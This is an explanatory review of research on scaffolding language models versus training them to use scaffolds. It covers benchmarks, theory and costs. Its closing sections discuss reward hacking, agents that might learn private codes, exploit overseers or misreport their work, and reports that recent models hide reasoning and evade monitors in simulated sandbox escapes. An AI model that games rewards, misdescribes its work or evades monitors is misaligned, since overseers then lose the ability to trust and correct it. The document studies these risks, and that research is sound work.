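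Gai and colleagues tried to rule out poor training as the cause. They varied the share of ordinary solutions from 0% to 100%, the number of traces from 1,000 to 20,000 and the length of training from 3,000 to 8,000 updates. They also took traces from the unfamiliar puzzles and tried leaving out the verifier's scores. With the backtracking scaffold, accuracy rose quickly until ordinary solutions made up about 30% of the mixture, then levelled off near the base model's score. Increasing the number of traces twentyfold made almost no difference.

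However, they used only imitation training, which breaks down in research they cite when the student's capacity is limited. Another method, such as correcting the student's own attempts, might have narrowed the gap.

### Three changes that narrow the gap

The simplest change is to use a larger student. Gai and colleagues tried students with 100,000 to 11.5 million parameters and kept the teacher the same. On the Sokoban puzzles, the largest students outperformed the backtracking teacher. With A\* search, the gap shrank from 65 points to 13, but no student matched the teacher. A larger model would probably solve more puzzles even without the traces, so outperforming a teacher built around a small model is weak evidence that the student learned the search.

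A simpler scaffold also helps. In one version of the bracket task, the scaffold deletes the last four brackets whenever a verifier flags a mistake, and the model writes them again. The student learns to write a special marker to start this process. In the table, which gives the percentage of valid strings, the teacher uses a perfect verifier and the student's training data included some traces with unfamiliar frequencies.

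| | Familiar frequencies | Reversed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 94.7 | 65.0 |
| Base model in the scaffold | 99.6 | 87.3 |
| Student, with its deletions carried out | 97.0 | 67.7 |
| Student, with no deletions | 95.7 | 47.0 |

The student recovered about half of this teacher's gain on familiar strings and very little of it on the others, although Gai and colleagues say that it recovers the teacher's accuracy on familiar strings. It also still needed a program to delete the four brackets when the student wrote its marker. Without the deletions, it did worse than the base model on reversed frequencies.

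The third change lets the model write a longer chain of reasoning. The test was arithmetic in which every result is the remainder after division by 11. To work out (3 + 4) × 5, for example, a model first writes 7 × 5 and then the answer, 2, because 35 leaves a remainder of 2. Each problem had 20 operations, and different models learned to write different numbers of steps before answering. The scaffold sampled 16 candidates for each next step and used a perfect checker to find a correct one.

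In the scaffold, models were accurate no matter how few steps they had learned to write. Without it, models that wrote short chains did far worse, but accuracy jumped between 18 and 19 written steps and then matched the scaffold. A model that writes 19 of the 20 steps has only one calculation left to do when it answers, so the models had to write out nearly every step to do without the scaffold. The experiment shows that a long chain of reasoning can make a scaffold unnecessary, but it doesn't show that a model can learn the scaffold's way of searching, because these models learned from correct worked solutions rather than the scaffold's traces.

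### Competition mathematics

Gai and colleagues also tested a pretrained model, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition mathematics. The scaffold arranges calls in a tree. In the largest version, the model makes 64 separate attempts at a problem, combines them in groups of four into 16 new solutions, then combines those into four, and the four into one. That takes 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 calls.

The model solved about 31% of the test problems in a single attempt and 43.6% with the scaffold, which used 85 calls. The researchers then joined the outputs from each successful run into one long text and trained students to write it from start to finish. The students levelled off near 36%, so their gain over a single attempt was less than half of the scaffold's.

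The student recovered most of the gain when the trees were small. As the trees grew, only the teacher kept improving, and the student's accuracy collapsed when solutions went through three rounds of combining. A text that joins 85 outputs is very long, and its length may have been as much of a problem as the reasoning.

Training more of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's weights added only about two points. A student with four billion parameters scored higher than the teacher, but the larger model was presumably better at mathematics to begin with, and a developer who can run it could also put it in the scaffold. The student also doesn't generate much less text than the scaffold. It has to produce all the attempts itself, one after another, whereas a scaffold can run them in parallel.

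Some traces are too long to train on. QED-Nano, a four-billion-parameter model for writing proofs, did not clearly improve with trees of five to seven calls. It did improve with a tree of 40 calls, but the full trace was about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times the context window of 262,000, so Gai and colleagues did not train a student on it.

### Searching a map one road at a time

These experiments can't establish a general limit, because a larger student might match any particular teacher. Gai and colleagues prove such a limit for a simpler problem, which is to decide whether a map of one-way roads contains a route from one town to another.

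Suppose a map has six towns, A to F, and five roads: A→B, A→C, B→D, D→F and E→F. We want to know whether someone can get from A to F. In the scaffold, the model only checks whether there is a road from one town to another, such as from B to D, by looking up a single entry in a table. The scaffold does the rest with breadth-first search, which finds every town one road away from A, then every town two roads away, and so on.

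| Round | Roads out of | Towns not yet reached | Model calls | Newly reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C, D, E, F | 5 | B, C |
| 2 | B, C | D, E, F | 6 | D |
| 3 | D | E, F | 2 | F |

The scaffold finds F after 13 calls. If the question had been about E, it would have made one more call, to check for a road from F to E, and then run out of towns to search from, so the answer would be no. With N towns, the search takes at most N² calls, and the scaffold only has to store which towns it has reached and which ones it is searching from.

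A student without the scaffold gets the whole table at once and must answer yes or no. This is difficult because it has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. One layer might combine single roads into two-road trips, the next might combine those into four-road trips, and ten such layers would cover trips of up to 1,024 roads. The shortest route on a large enough map could be longer than that.

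That is only one method, and the theorem has to rule out every method. It relies on earlier proofs that a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ if its number of layers is fixed and its numerical precision is limited. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of simple logic gates, including gates that output whichever value most of their inputs have. As the input gets longer, the number of gates may grow as a power of its length, but the number of layers stays the same.

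Route-finding belongs to another class, NL, which contains the problems that a machine could solve with very little memory if it always guessed correctly. A traveller who guesses the right road at every junction needs to remember only the current town. Route-finding is also one of the hardest problems in NL, because a very shallow circuit can turn any other problem in the class into a route-finding problem. If a TC⁰ circuit could find routes on every map, TC⁰ would contain all of NL. Gai and colleagues assume the widely believed conjecture that it doesn't, and conclude that no such student can match the scaffold on all maps.

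A short chain of reasoning doesn't help. Here "short" means that the chain's length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, n. If a chain contains c · log₂ n symbols from an alphabet of k, the number of possible chains is

k^(c · log₂ n) = n^(c · log₂ k).

For an input of a million characters, a chain of 20 symbols drawn from an alphabet of two could take about a million forms. A circuit can check all the possible chains at once for a valid run that ends in "yes". This takes many more gates but only two more layers, so the problem would still be in TC⁰.

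### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not rule out solving the problem with a long chain of reasoning. A model with enough room to write could carry out the breadth-first search itself, listing the towns it had reached after each round. This fits the arithmetic experiment, in which the model performed as well as the scaffold once it wrote out nearly every step.

The theorem also doesn't apply to tasks of limited size. A five-by-five grid can hold a box, a player and three walls in only so many arrangements, so a large enough network could handle all of them. As the maps grow, the theorem implies that even a much wider student fails unless it also gains layers or writes a longer chain. The theorem is therefore a poor explanation of why larger students did better at Sokoban, but it describes a similar obstacle on problems that can grow without limit.

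Nor does it cover models that learn to use a scaffold which stays in place, as in recursive agent optimization.

### Calls and returns

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, by Yang and colleagues, analyses a very simple recursive scaffold. The model can write a call, which pauses its current context and starts a sub-agent, or a return, which sends back the answer. The paper distinguishes the total length of all open contexts from the length of the longest one. Only the longest has to fit in the model's window, because a program can store the paused ones elsewhere.

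Unlimited depth allows exponentially longer computations in the same window because the questions agents pass to sub-agents stay short even when the computation is long. For example, suppose an agent has to find out what a computer that writes on a long tape has left in one square after step 1,000,000. It needs only the contents of a few neighbouring squares one step earlier, which it can ask sub-agents for. Each question contains little more than a step number and a position, and one million takes just 20 binary digits.

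Recursion takes an enormous amount of computation, because the questions go back a million layers and the agents will repeat the same work many times unless something stores their answers. The sub-agents also need access to the original input, so recursion doesn't shorten a document that one agent has to read in full.

In this theory, no fixed control program can solve a larger class of problems than simple calls and returns can, given the same context limit and recursion depth. A more elaborate scaffold may still save time or prevent mistakes. Within a single context, no way of managing the text can do better than compaction, so a student working alone in a limited window can't match unlimited recursion.

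Yang and colleagues tested models on a four-by-four Go board, using new positions like those in training and others that needed longer searches. In the positions that needed longer searches, the recursive model reproduced the solver's whole search 38.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a model that wrote the search as one text and 5.6% for one that could erase finished work and keep summaries.

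### When one text has enough room

A student might fail even if the whole trace fits in its window and it has the capacity to follow the trace. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer reading the full text of a recursive run can identify the currently open sub-problem and write the same next token as the recursive model, using only a fixed number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters.

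This doesn't contradict the theorem about maps, because the text here can be as long as the recursion requires. On new problems like those in training, the model that read everything eventually matched the recursive one, but it needed more examples.

The non-recursive model did much worse on unfamiliar problems because it had learned shortcuts. Such a model can copy earlier values, or it can use whether the last token's position is odd or even, if that always reveals the answer in training. When Yang and colleagues broke that link, the model was right 9.7% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the recursive model, which had no access to that position.

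Shortcuts may therefore explain some of the students' trouble with unfamiliar brackets and puzzles. They are a less plausible explanation for the gap on familiar ones, where a shortcut that worked in training should usually still work.

### Deeper nesting than in training

A student without a scaffold also has to keep track of nested problems. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2026) tested this with true-or-false expressions. For example, "(1 or 1) and (1 or 0)" and "1 and (0 or (not 0))" both have three operations, but the first is nested two deep and the second three deep. Depth here refers to nesting within the expression, not layers of model calls.

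He trained small GPT-2 models on expressions with at most five operations, then tested them on longer and deeper ones. The average correlation between depth and accuracy was −0.92 among expressions of equal length, while the correlation between length and accuracy was only −0.21 among expressions of equal depth. Adding operations side by side reduced accuracy only slightly, but accuracy on deeply nested expressions fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

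He attributes this to the number of layers, arguing that each layer can resolve only one level of nesting. Some evidence from inside the networks supports this, since the right answer appeared in later layers when the nesting was deeper. But models with eight layers did at most one percentage point better than models with four, up to a nesting depth of ten. If the number of layers were the main limit, the larger models should have handled several more levels. More likely, neither group of models learned a rule that works beyond the depths in its training examples.

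A scaffold reduced the problem. In each pass, one model finds the innermost expressions ready to evaluate, and another replaces them with their values. A program repeats this until a single value is left. At a nesting depth of 12, the scaffold was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the model alone. It still lost accuracy as the nesting got deeper, because a mistake in any pass can make the final value wrong. Looping a model without separating the two jobs was worse than not looping at all, with accuracy near zero by a depth of eight.

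### A student that can still delegate

Results from a method called MASS seem more encouraging. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B write instructions for a team of sub-agents, judge the team's work and revise the instructions. They then trained the model to imitate the best runs. They removed the team instructions from the root agent's prompt, and they say the model internalised the workflow.

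But this student still works in the same coding scaffold and has the tool for starting sub-agents. It has learned to organise a team without instructions. On bare research tasks, the original model delegated in one of 110 runs, compared with 48 after one round of training and 87 after two.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the models' work. After one round of training on multi-agent runs, the student won 68.3% of comparisons with the original model. A student trained on single-agent runs won 64.0%, though its training used about 1.4 times as many tokens.

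The comparison isn't well matched because the multi-agent student had practised on eight tasks and the single-agent student on four. Both students had also practised four of the five test tasks. On the fifth, the multi-agent student won 48.3% of comparisons with the original model, so it was no better than before training. A smaller single-agent student also won 48.3%.

In a closer comparison, both students trained on 17 runs of the same four tasks. The multi-agent student won 56.0% of its comparisons with the original model, and the single-agent student won 44.0%. But the multi-agent runs contained more text, and the judges had preferred the work in them 85% of the time. A model may learn more from better examples, which would be a good reason to use a team to produce training data, even if the trained model will work without one.

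The student also did much worse than its teachers, winning only 17.3% of comparisons with the best runs of the model that had team instructions. When Lee and colleagues told both the student and the original model to organise a team, the student's win rate over the original fell from 62.4% to 53.5%. Much of its advantage therefore came from delegating without being told to.

Some gains from training came without delegation. On MLR-Bench, a test of writing machine-learning papers, the average score rose from 1.58 to 2.40 out of ten after two rounds of training, but none of the models started a sub-agent in any run. The trained model finished 50 of 60 papers, compared with 31 for the original, and its finished papers were no better on average than the original's.

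## Which approach holds up as models change?

A company that spends a month getting a model to delegate may see a better model come out soon afterwards. If it built a scaffold around the old model, it can put the new one inside, although some parts of the scaffold may no longer help. If it trained the old model instead, the company has to train again, because the improvement is in the old model's weights.

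### Four views of what will last

The usual argument against scaffolds comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that researchers in fields such as chess, Go and speech recognition kept building human knowledge into their programs, and that general methods using more computation overtook those programs. By the same reasoning, an engineer's plan for dividing a task is human knowledge that a better model will make unnecessary.

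In *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, Alex Zhang (2026) accepts that betting on better neural networks alone was sensible for years after 2017. But Zhang, one of the developers of recursive language models, expects future language models to be what people now call scaffolds. In the older sense, a language model is any probabilistic function from text to text. A scaffold with a neural network inside it also takes in text and returns text, so the whole system is a language model in that sense. Zhang also thinks current networks are so capable that people get far less out of them than they could.

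The definition doesn't settle whether a particular scaffold will last, because a system can count as a language model and still contain instructions that the next network doesn't need. The claim that people underuse models is easier to test. Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026), in *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis*, argue that the next big improvement will come from models that manage their own calls. They criticize hand-built scaffolds, which they say suit narrow problems and need frequent updates. They want people to define only the ways a model can divide a task, such as code that calls a model in a loop. Training would then teach the model which way to choose.

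Their main argument is that a model can split an unfamiliar problem into familiar pieces, as trained models did with long lists. This works only if finding the right split is also a familiar kind of problem. GPT-5.2's failures on LongCoT-mini suggest that it often isn't, at least without hints.

Zhang, Li and Khattab report that after reinforcement learning on short texts with a single needle, Qwen3-4B in the recursive scaffold went from solving almost none of the million-token MRCRv2 tests to solving all of them. The gain is striking for a small model, but the training changed the model's weights, so it doesn't show that the original model only needed a better scaffold.

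Gandhi and colleagues conclude that developers should train models to use scaffolds, instead of only designing scaffolds around models. Karten and colleagues expect such training to become the main way models gain new abilities on long tasks, because current models leave many features of their scaffold, Prime Agent, unused.

These researchers largely agree on keeping a general scaffold and training the model to use it. The Bitter Lesson is a strong argument against hand-written plans for particular tasks, but a much weaker one against a Python session and a function for calling a model, because these contain no plan and let the model use more computation.

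### Claude Opus 5 in four scaffolds

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 seem to support the idea that people underuse models. In this benchmark, an agent has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games by playing them. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number people needed on their first try.

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model an official score of 30.2%. In Prime Agent, Karten and colleagues report 95.5% for the same model, the best of three runs that all scored at least 95%. NVIDIA reports 100% with AVO, a coding agent with long-term memory and a supervisor that redirects it when it gets stuck.

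Karten and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between 30.2% and 95.5% doesn't measure Prime Agent's contribution. They used the 25 public games, while the official score appears to come from a different, semi-private set. The public games may be easier, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on them in the official scaffold but has an official score of 7.8%. Karten and colleagues also adapted their prompt from an earlier project on the same benchmark. Still, these differences seem unlikely to explain the 65-point gap.

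The gap is also weak evidence for recursion. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple loop in which Opus 5 had a shell, file tools and a log of its past moves. The model wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games and scored higher than it had in Prime Agent, so code and a record of the game may be enough without sub-agents.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison that uses the same model and the same public games. The official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, as it does when training and deploying the model. The score rose from 13.3%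 to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

Karten and colleagues list compaction among the features built for earlier models that now get in the way. Prime Agent still compacts its context, but it keeps the full history where code can retrieve it. Compaction helped GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had trained with it and the alternative was to lose old messages. Whether part of a scaffold is out of date therefore depends on the model's training and on what would replace that part.

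ARC Prize deliberately chose a plain scaffold. According to The Decoder, the organization argues that a truly general system shouldn't need outside help with a new task. Using a plain scaffold is a reasonable way to compare models, but the results can greatly understate what a developer could get from them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also allows results from a second scaffold, which preserves a model's reasoning and compacts long histories.

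### Does an elaborate scaffold still help?

On software and research tasks, evaluators have found much smaller differences. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, compared its own general scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex. It measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it in about half of attempts.

METR had already tested Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. It had tested GPT-5 in Triframe, where sub-agents suggest and rate possible actions before each step. METR then ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, their developers' own coding agents, and resampled the results many times to compare the scaffolds. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

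The coding agents may have been at a disadvantage because their designers expect a person to check in regularly. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its work by offering further help, even though there was no user. A shortage of tokens is a less likely explanation, since giving Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

METR first developed Triframe for o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model. Preliminary measurements suggest that GPT-5 does better in Triframe than in ReAct, while Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct. This is some evidence that a scaffold built for one model can still help a later one from the same company, though another company's model may do better with a simpler scaffold.

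Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold, and the prediction failed. The study ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds were 14 points apart, or 28 after Starace excluded attempts affected by a software fault. GPT-5.5's were six points apart.

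Starace's ReAct scaffold had different web tools from the other two, which may explain some of the gap. All the models also ran with reasoning mode off, so a separate planning step may have helped them more than it would in normal use.

Some developers have found that removing structure works better. Anthropic, for example, advises cutting unnecessary sub-agents. Tufa Labs, a winner in ARC Prize's 2026 competition, found that hand-crafted tools made its agent perform worse. ARC Prize reports that the team attributed its gains to better base models and to using images.

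Scaffolds tuned automatically for one model can also work with another. *HarnessCompass* (2026) tuned a scaffold on GPT-5.4's runs, then used it unchanged with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 73.8% of the tasks, compared with 70.0% in a bare command-line scaffold. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), a scaffold tuned with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the score of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 from 30.0 to 35.6. But when the method didn't select for changes likely to generalise, the resulting scaffold lowered Haiku's score to 26.9. Neither experiment moved a scaffold to a clearly stronger model, as a developer does when upgrading.

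### Training in one scaffold and working in another

Models also carry over habits from the scaffolds in which they trained. Karten and colleagues had three models look for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps, and the scaffold had little effect on the best results. But DeepSeek V4 Pro ran about six times as many side experiments per training run in Prime Agent as in Claude Code. Karten and colleagues suggest this may be because DeepSeek's own scaffold lets the model run code in a similar way to Prime Agent.

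*OpenForgeRL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how well training carries over. Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning on everyday office tasks, such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets. One version was trained only in ZeroClaw, a lightweight scaffold, and another in three scaffolds. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved.

| Training | In ZeroClaw | In OpenClaw | In Codex |
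|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| All three scaffolds | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

Training in ZeroClaw added 13.5 points in ZeroClaw itself, but only 3.3 in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex. Training in all three scaffolds added 20.3 points in Codex, so Codex was not simply too hard for the model. This joint training even improved the ZeroClaw score slightly.

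*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) varied the scaffold more systematically. It divided the scaffold into five parts: the system prompt, the tools, the format of returned results, context management and the workflow. With three versions of each part, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible scaffolds. The researchers trained the model on 18 of them, chosen so that every pairing of versions from two different parts appeared exactly twice. They tested it on 18 other combinations and in Claude Code.

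| Qwen3-30B-A3B on office tasks | Original scaffold | 18 new combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | not reported | 34.8 | 37.6 |
| Trained in the original scaffold | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| Trained in 18 scaffolds | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

Training in one scaffold still helped elsewhere, by 13.3 points in the new combinations and 8.5 in Claude Code. Training in 18 scaffolds almost eliminated the drop in the new combinations, with hardly any loss in the original scaffold. Claude Code remained harder, perhaps because it differs from the training scaffolds in ways that the five parts don't capture.

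Training in one scaffold doesn't always help in another. On PinchBench, another set of practical tasks, it slightly lowered the model's score in Claude Code, from 51.5 to 50.3. With a smaller model and the same training budget, training in all 243 scaffolds worked less well than training in the chosen 18.

Imitation seems especially likely to teach habits that suit only one scaffold. In *CoTrace* (2026), a model solved 34.7% of a set of programming problems in a simple third-party scaffold before training and 24.7% after imitation training. The trained model often stopped without submitting any code changes. It still solved 35.0% in a scaffold developed alongside the model, so it had not lost the ability. Reinforcement learning brought the score in the third-party scaffold back up to 36.7%.

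Training a model in one scaffold doesn't always hurt its performance in others. *SKT* (2026) found that imitation training in one scaffold improved scores in another in all four comparisons, though always by less than training in the scaffold used for the test. In one comparison, half of the gain carried over. *Harness-S* (2026) found that gains from reinforcement learning also carried over to Claude Code and OpenClaw, but scores there stayed below those in the training scaffold.

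Some model developers now train their models in a variety of scaffolds. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training in many small scaffolds built from the same basic loop. Commercial scaffolds are harder to use this way because their parts depend on each other, so developers can't easily change one part at a time.

None of these experiments isolates delegation. A model trained to start sub-agents from a Python loop may have trouble in a scaffold where it must write out each request separately. It could still divide the task well, but nobody has measured how much of that skill would transfer.

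### What each approach costs

| | Fixed model in a scaffold | Model trained to use the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Any model, including one behind a paid service | The weights, or a service that can train them |
| Work before use | Building and testing the scaffold | The same, plus practice tasks, scoring and training |
| When a better model appears | Swap the model, test again and perhaps adjust the scaffold | Train the new model and test again |
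| Cost per run | Often a more expensive model, which may waste calls | Often a smaller model, which may need fewer calls |

Training requires access to a model's weights, which is a serious limitation because outside developers usually can't get the weights of the strongest models. Yu and colleagues' trained model completed 31.7% of the office tasks on all three attempts, compared with 70.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, which had none of this training. A trained open model can therefore improve greatly on its original version and still be a worse choice than a stronger fixed model.

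The computing needed for training can be modest. Training RLM-Qwen3-8B took 48 hours on one H100 chip, which would cost about $150 at $3 an hour. Yu and colleagues used eight of the newer B200 chips, with 343 office tasks for reinforcement learning. Creating the tasks and checking the answers may cost more than the computing. A new model needs new training, but a developer can reuse the tasks, the scoring programs and perhaps the recorded runs.

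Fitting a scaffold to a new model also costs money. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models. At $4,000 a week, that would cost $8,000 to $12,000, far more than the chip time for RLM-Qwen3-8B. Models may take over some of this work. In *Self-Harness* (2026), fixed models proposed changes to their own scaffolds, and a program accepted only changes that passed its tests. Scores rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

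*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that the choice of scaffold changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40, while success rates for the same model differed by at most eight points. Training can also change how long a model works on a task. RLM-27B needed far fewer turns after training, while the recursive agent on DeepDive learned to work much longer.

If training costs T and saves s per run, it pays for itself after T/s runs. Suppose preparing the tasks, training and testing together cost $5,000, and the trained model saves 20 cents per run. The developer breaks even after 25,000 runs, or about 140 a day if a better model replaces this one after six months. A developer with less traffic would lose money unless the training also made the answers better.

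A company that makes its own models can spread the cost of training over all its customers. It can also train each new model in its scaffold before release, as OpenAI does with retained reasoning and compaction. Other developers can get some of the same benefit without training by choosing a model already trained in a scaffold like theirs.

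## Which approach leaves work that people can check?

Cost and scores matter little if nobody can tell whether the answer is right. When 200 sub-agents have counted 100,000 questions in batches of 500, no one will recount the whole list, but the scaffold can record what each sub-agent received and returned so that a person can recount a few batches. Checking ten batches at random has about a 90% chance of finding a mistake if 40 of the 200 counts are wrong, but only a 5% chance if one is wrong.

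### The case for visible steps

The same record can help people detect harmful plans. A sub-agent starts with an empty context, so a root agent delegating part of a harmful task would have to request it in writing. The record helps less if the root agent can split the task into pieces that each look innocent, because a reviewer would then have to read many messages together to see the plan.

Messages have to be faithful as well as readable. A faithful message reflects what the model actually did. "I read all 500 questions" is easy to understand, but it is unfaithful if the sub-agent only searched for the word "where".

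Visible steps have already helped people find ordinary mistakes, such as DeepSeek's mix-up over magic numbers and GPT-5.2's brute-force attempts at mathematics. But both were fixed models and neither was concealing anything, which made the mistakes easier to find.

### Iterated amplification and process supervision

Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) as a way to train models on questions too hard for a person to answer or grade. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to imitate the whole team of person and copies, which makes it a better helper in the next round. They hoped the model would stay as trustworthy as the person organising the work.

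The experiments used five small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, and a program took the person's place. They showed that the training can work when someone already knows how to split the problem, but they didn't test whether people can split real problems this way. The imitation step also hides the work because the trained model answers at once, so anyone who wants to see the steps has to put the question to the team again.

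Ought, a non-profit research lab, made a related case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022). It wanted developers to build systems from steps that people understand and to give feedback on those steps. Feedback on outcomes helps little with long-range forecasts, because the outcomes take years to arrive. A system that learns only from measured outcomes may also learn to game the measurement.

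An early comparison partly supported Ought's view. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind found that feedback on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as feedback on the reasoning steps. But for the reasoning to be correct too, the models needed feedback on the steps or a learned substitute for it.

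Developers have mostly trained models on results instead of using iterated amplification. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes how reasoning models are commonly trained. A model first imitates long written reasoning, then trains by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Moonshot also ended Kimi K2.5's training with a reward that depended only on the result. The MASS method of Lee and colleagues is closer to iterated amplification, because a model organises a team and then trains to imitate the team's best runs. But the model also judges the work, so no person oversees each round.

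### A disagreement from 2023

Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (July 2023) that agents composed of many model calls are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, as long as each call does a task that people understand and passes on results that they can read. A better scaffold also lets developers reach a given level of ability with a weaker model, which Christiano thought less likely to deceive them.

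Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. Habryka knew of no fairly chosen task on which starting a sub-process and passing its answer back worked better than a good prompt, and thought that AutoGPT, a popular agent at the time, did not really work. Human-like steps also did not seem to Habryka a good description of trained models, since the programming model Codex appeared to solve most problems in one shot. Habryka expected developers to rely on end-to-end training, in which a reward for the final result shapes the whole system, and expected this to greatly improve performance and produce agents that were hard to audit.

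In reply, Christiano predicted that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference, probably less than training on human ratings had made. He gave about a 50% chance that splitting tasks among calls that can't see each other's context would obviously help, by about as much as written reasoning does. He also predicted that models trained by reinforcement learning would still use steps and sub-tasks that people could understand, at least superficially.

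The first prediction was wrong. In RAO's crafting game and in the tests of Qwen3-30B-A3B on longer inputs, the scaffold alone barely helped, and most of the gain came from training the model to use it. Habryka was right that training would matter a great deal.

However, Habryka was too pessimistic about splitting tasks. Another commenter immediately offered the Minecraft agent Voyager as a counterexample, and Habryka accepted it. Four months later, ADaPT provided another in TextCraft. Sub-agents have since helped fixed models on more varied tasks, though far from all, as Anthropic's advice to cut unnecessary sub-agents suggests. Christiano's even odds look about right, since splitting tasks has helped as much as he thought it might on very long inputs, but not in general.

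The prediction about comprehensible sub-tasks appears to have held up, since agents trained with RAO still pass on goals in English and combine results in Python. But neither side could settle in 2023 whether such text would remain a reliable guide to what the model was doing.

Christiano also thought that agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. Anthropic now lists reward hacking among the known weaknesses of agents. This only partly tests Christiano's view, because he had in mind agents composed of readable parts, and developers have since trained their agents heavily on results.

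### How training on results could change the messages

Suppose a root agent and its sub-agents are trained together and rewarded only for a correct final count. Training reinforces any message that leads to a correct count, whether or not a person could follow it. If the agents share weights, the sender and the reader change together, so they could settle on abbreviations that no one else understands. A penalty on length makes this more likely. Hugging Face's four-agent team trained with such a penalty and learned to use fewer tokens, but it may have just cut out repetition, so the drop isn't evidence of a private code.

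Some training designs should make such a code less likely. Moonshot froze its sub-agents during training, so the root agent had to write instructions an unchanged model could follow. In RAO's experiments on transcripts and research questions, a separate model reads each sub-agent's work to set its reward, so unintelligible work would presumably fail.

But grading visible work can also teach agents to write whatever satisfies the grader. A commenter on Christiano's post warned in 2023 that an agent whose actions need an overseer's approval may learn to exploit the overseer. A sub-agent could learn to describe a careful reading it never did. The reported benefits of rewarding each agent separately are higher success rates, which don't show that the agents describe their work more honestly.

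### Measurements of written reasoning

There is better evidence about a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations argued that monitoring this text was a promising way to catch misbehaviour but might not stay reliable. The researchers included Shlegeris, one of the inventors of iterated amplification.

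OpenAI then developed tests of how much a monitor can learn from a model's written reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors did better when they read the reasoning than when they saw only the model's actions. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning when asked, for example, to keep something out of it. This was reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning will have trouble hiding a plan. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell quickly with more training after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text.

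The results from November are less reassuring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, measured how well models control their reasoning and how well they solve problems without writing any reasoning down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control, so more training does not always reduce it. Better pretraining and some changes to the network's design improved unwritten reasoning. Both measures are indirect, because a model that could work silently may still write its reasoning down. Even so, Wang and colleagues expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

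The finding about pretraining matters for fixed models too. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning. A developer who never trains a model, but puts each new one into the same scaffold, will therefore get sub-agents that need to write less. Splitting a task may also increase the amount of unwritten reasoning, because small sub-tasks are easiest for a model to do without writing out the steps. But the scaffold still records each instruction and answer, and a small sub-task is easier to check by doing it again.

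Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave similar results. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows. When told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that had access only to their actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these changes came faster than they had expected.

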